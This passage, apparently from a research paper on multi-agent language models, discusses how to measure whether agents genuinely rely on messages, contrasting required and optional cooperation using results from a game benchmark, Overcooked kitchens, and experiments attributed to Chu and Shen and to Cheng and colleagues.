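Models that played the rest of the game well did not always coordinate well. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score of the 13 models, 11.8, but a coordination score of only 4.2. Gemma 4 26B had a much lower base score but a coordination score of 9.5.

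### Required and optional cooperation

These tasks show whether agents can use messages when they have no alternative, but not whether they do use them on questions that one agent can answer. A model that relies on a teammate for a random code word may still ignore a teammate's solution to an arithmetic problem because it can solve the problem itself.

Researchers often use the cooking game Overcooked to study handovers. In some of its kitchens, a counter separates the players and neither can reach everything needed to make and deliver a soup, so a good score shows that they cooperated. In others, either player can do the whole job, so a good score may come from one player working alone.

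ALEM contains the same contrast within one game. The agents could use the same message channel for all tasks, but removing the channel hardly affected the base score. Helpful and harmful messages may again have cancelled each other out, but a team that depends on messages for joint tasks doesn't necessarily need them for its other work.

Failure on these tasks is also limited evidence, because a team that can't pool a hundred shares of data may still benefit when one agent checks another's proof, which requires no private facts. Real projects often fall between these two cases. For example, any coding agent could read every file in a project, but it may rely on another agent's summary because reading them all would take too long.

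The best way to compare required and optional cooperation is to use the same questions for both. Chu and Shen ran each question in their manual task twice, once with the error code known to only one agent and once with it known to all. When only one agent knew the code, asking for it first raised accuracy from 74% to 100%. When every agent knew it, the agent with the manual could send the right row immediately, and accuracy was 100% with or without asking. Because the questions were the same, differences in difficulty can't explain why asking helped only when the code was private.

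A similar experiment could test whether agents use messages they don't need. In one version, each agent would receive half the facts, and in the other, every agent would receive all of them. In both versions, the researcher would replace the real messages with messages written for other questions. Cheng and colleagues found a large content effect with private facts and no measurable one on school arithmetic, but those were different tasks. If the same contrast appeared on identical questions, it would show that the agents could use the messages but didn't depend on them when they had all the facts.
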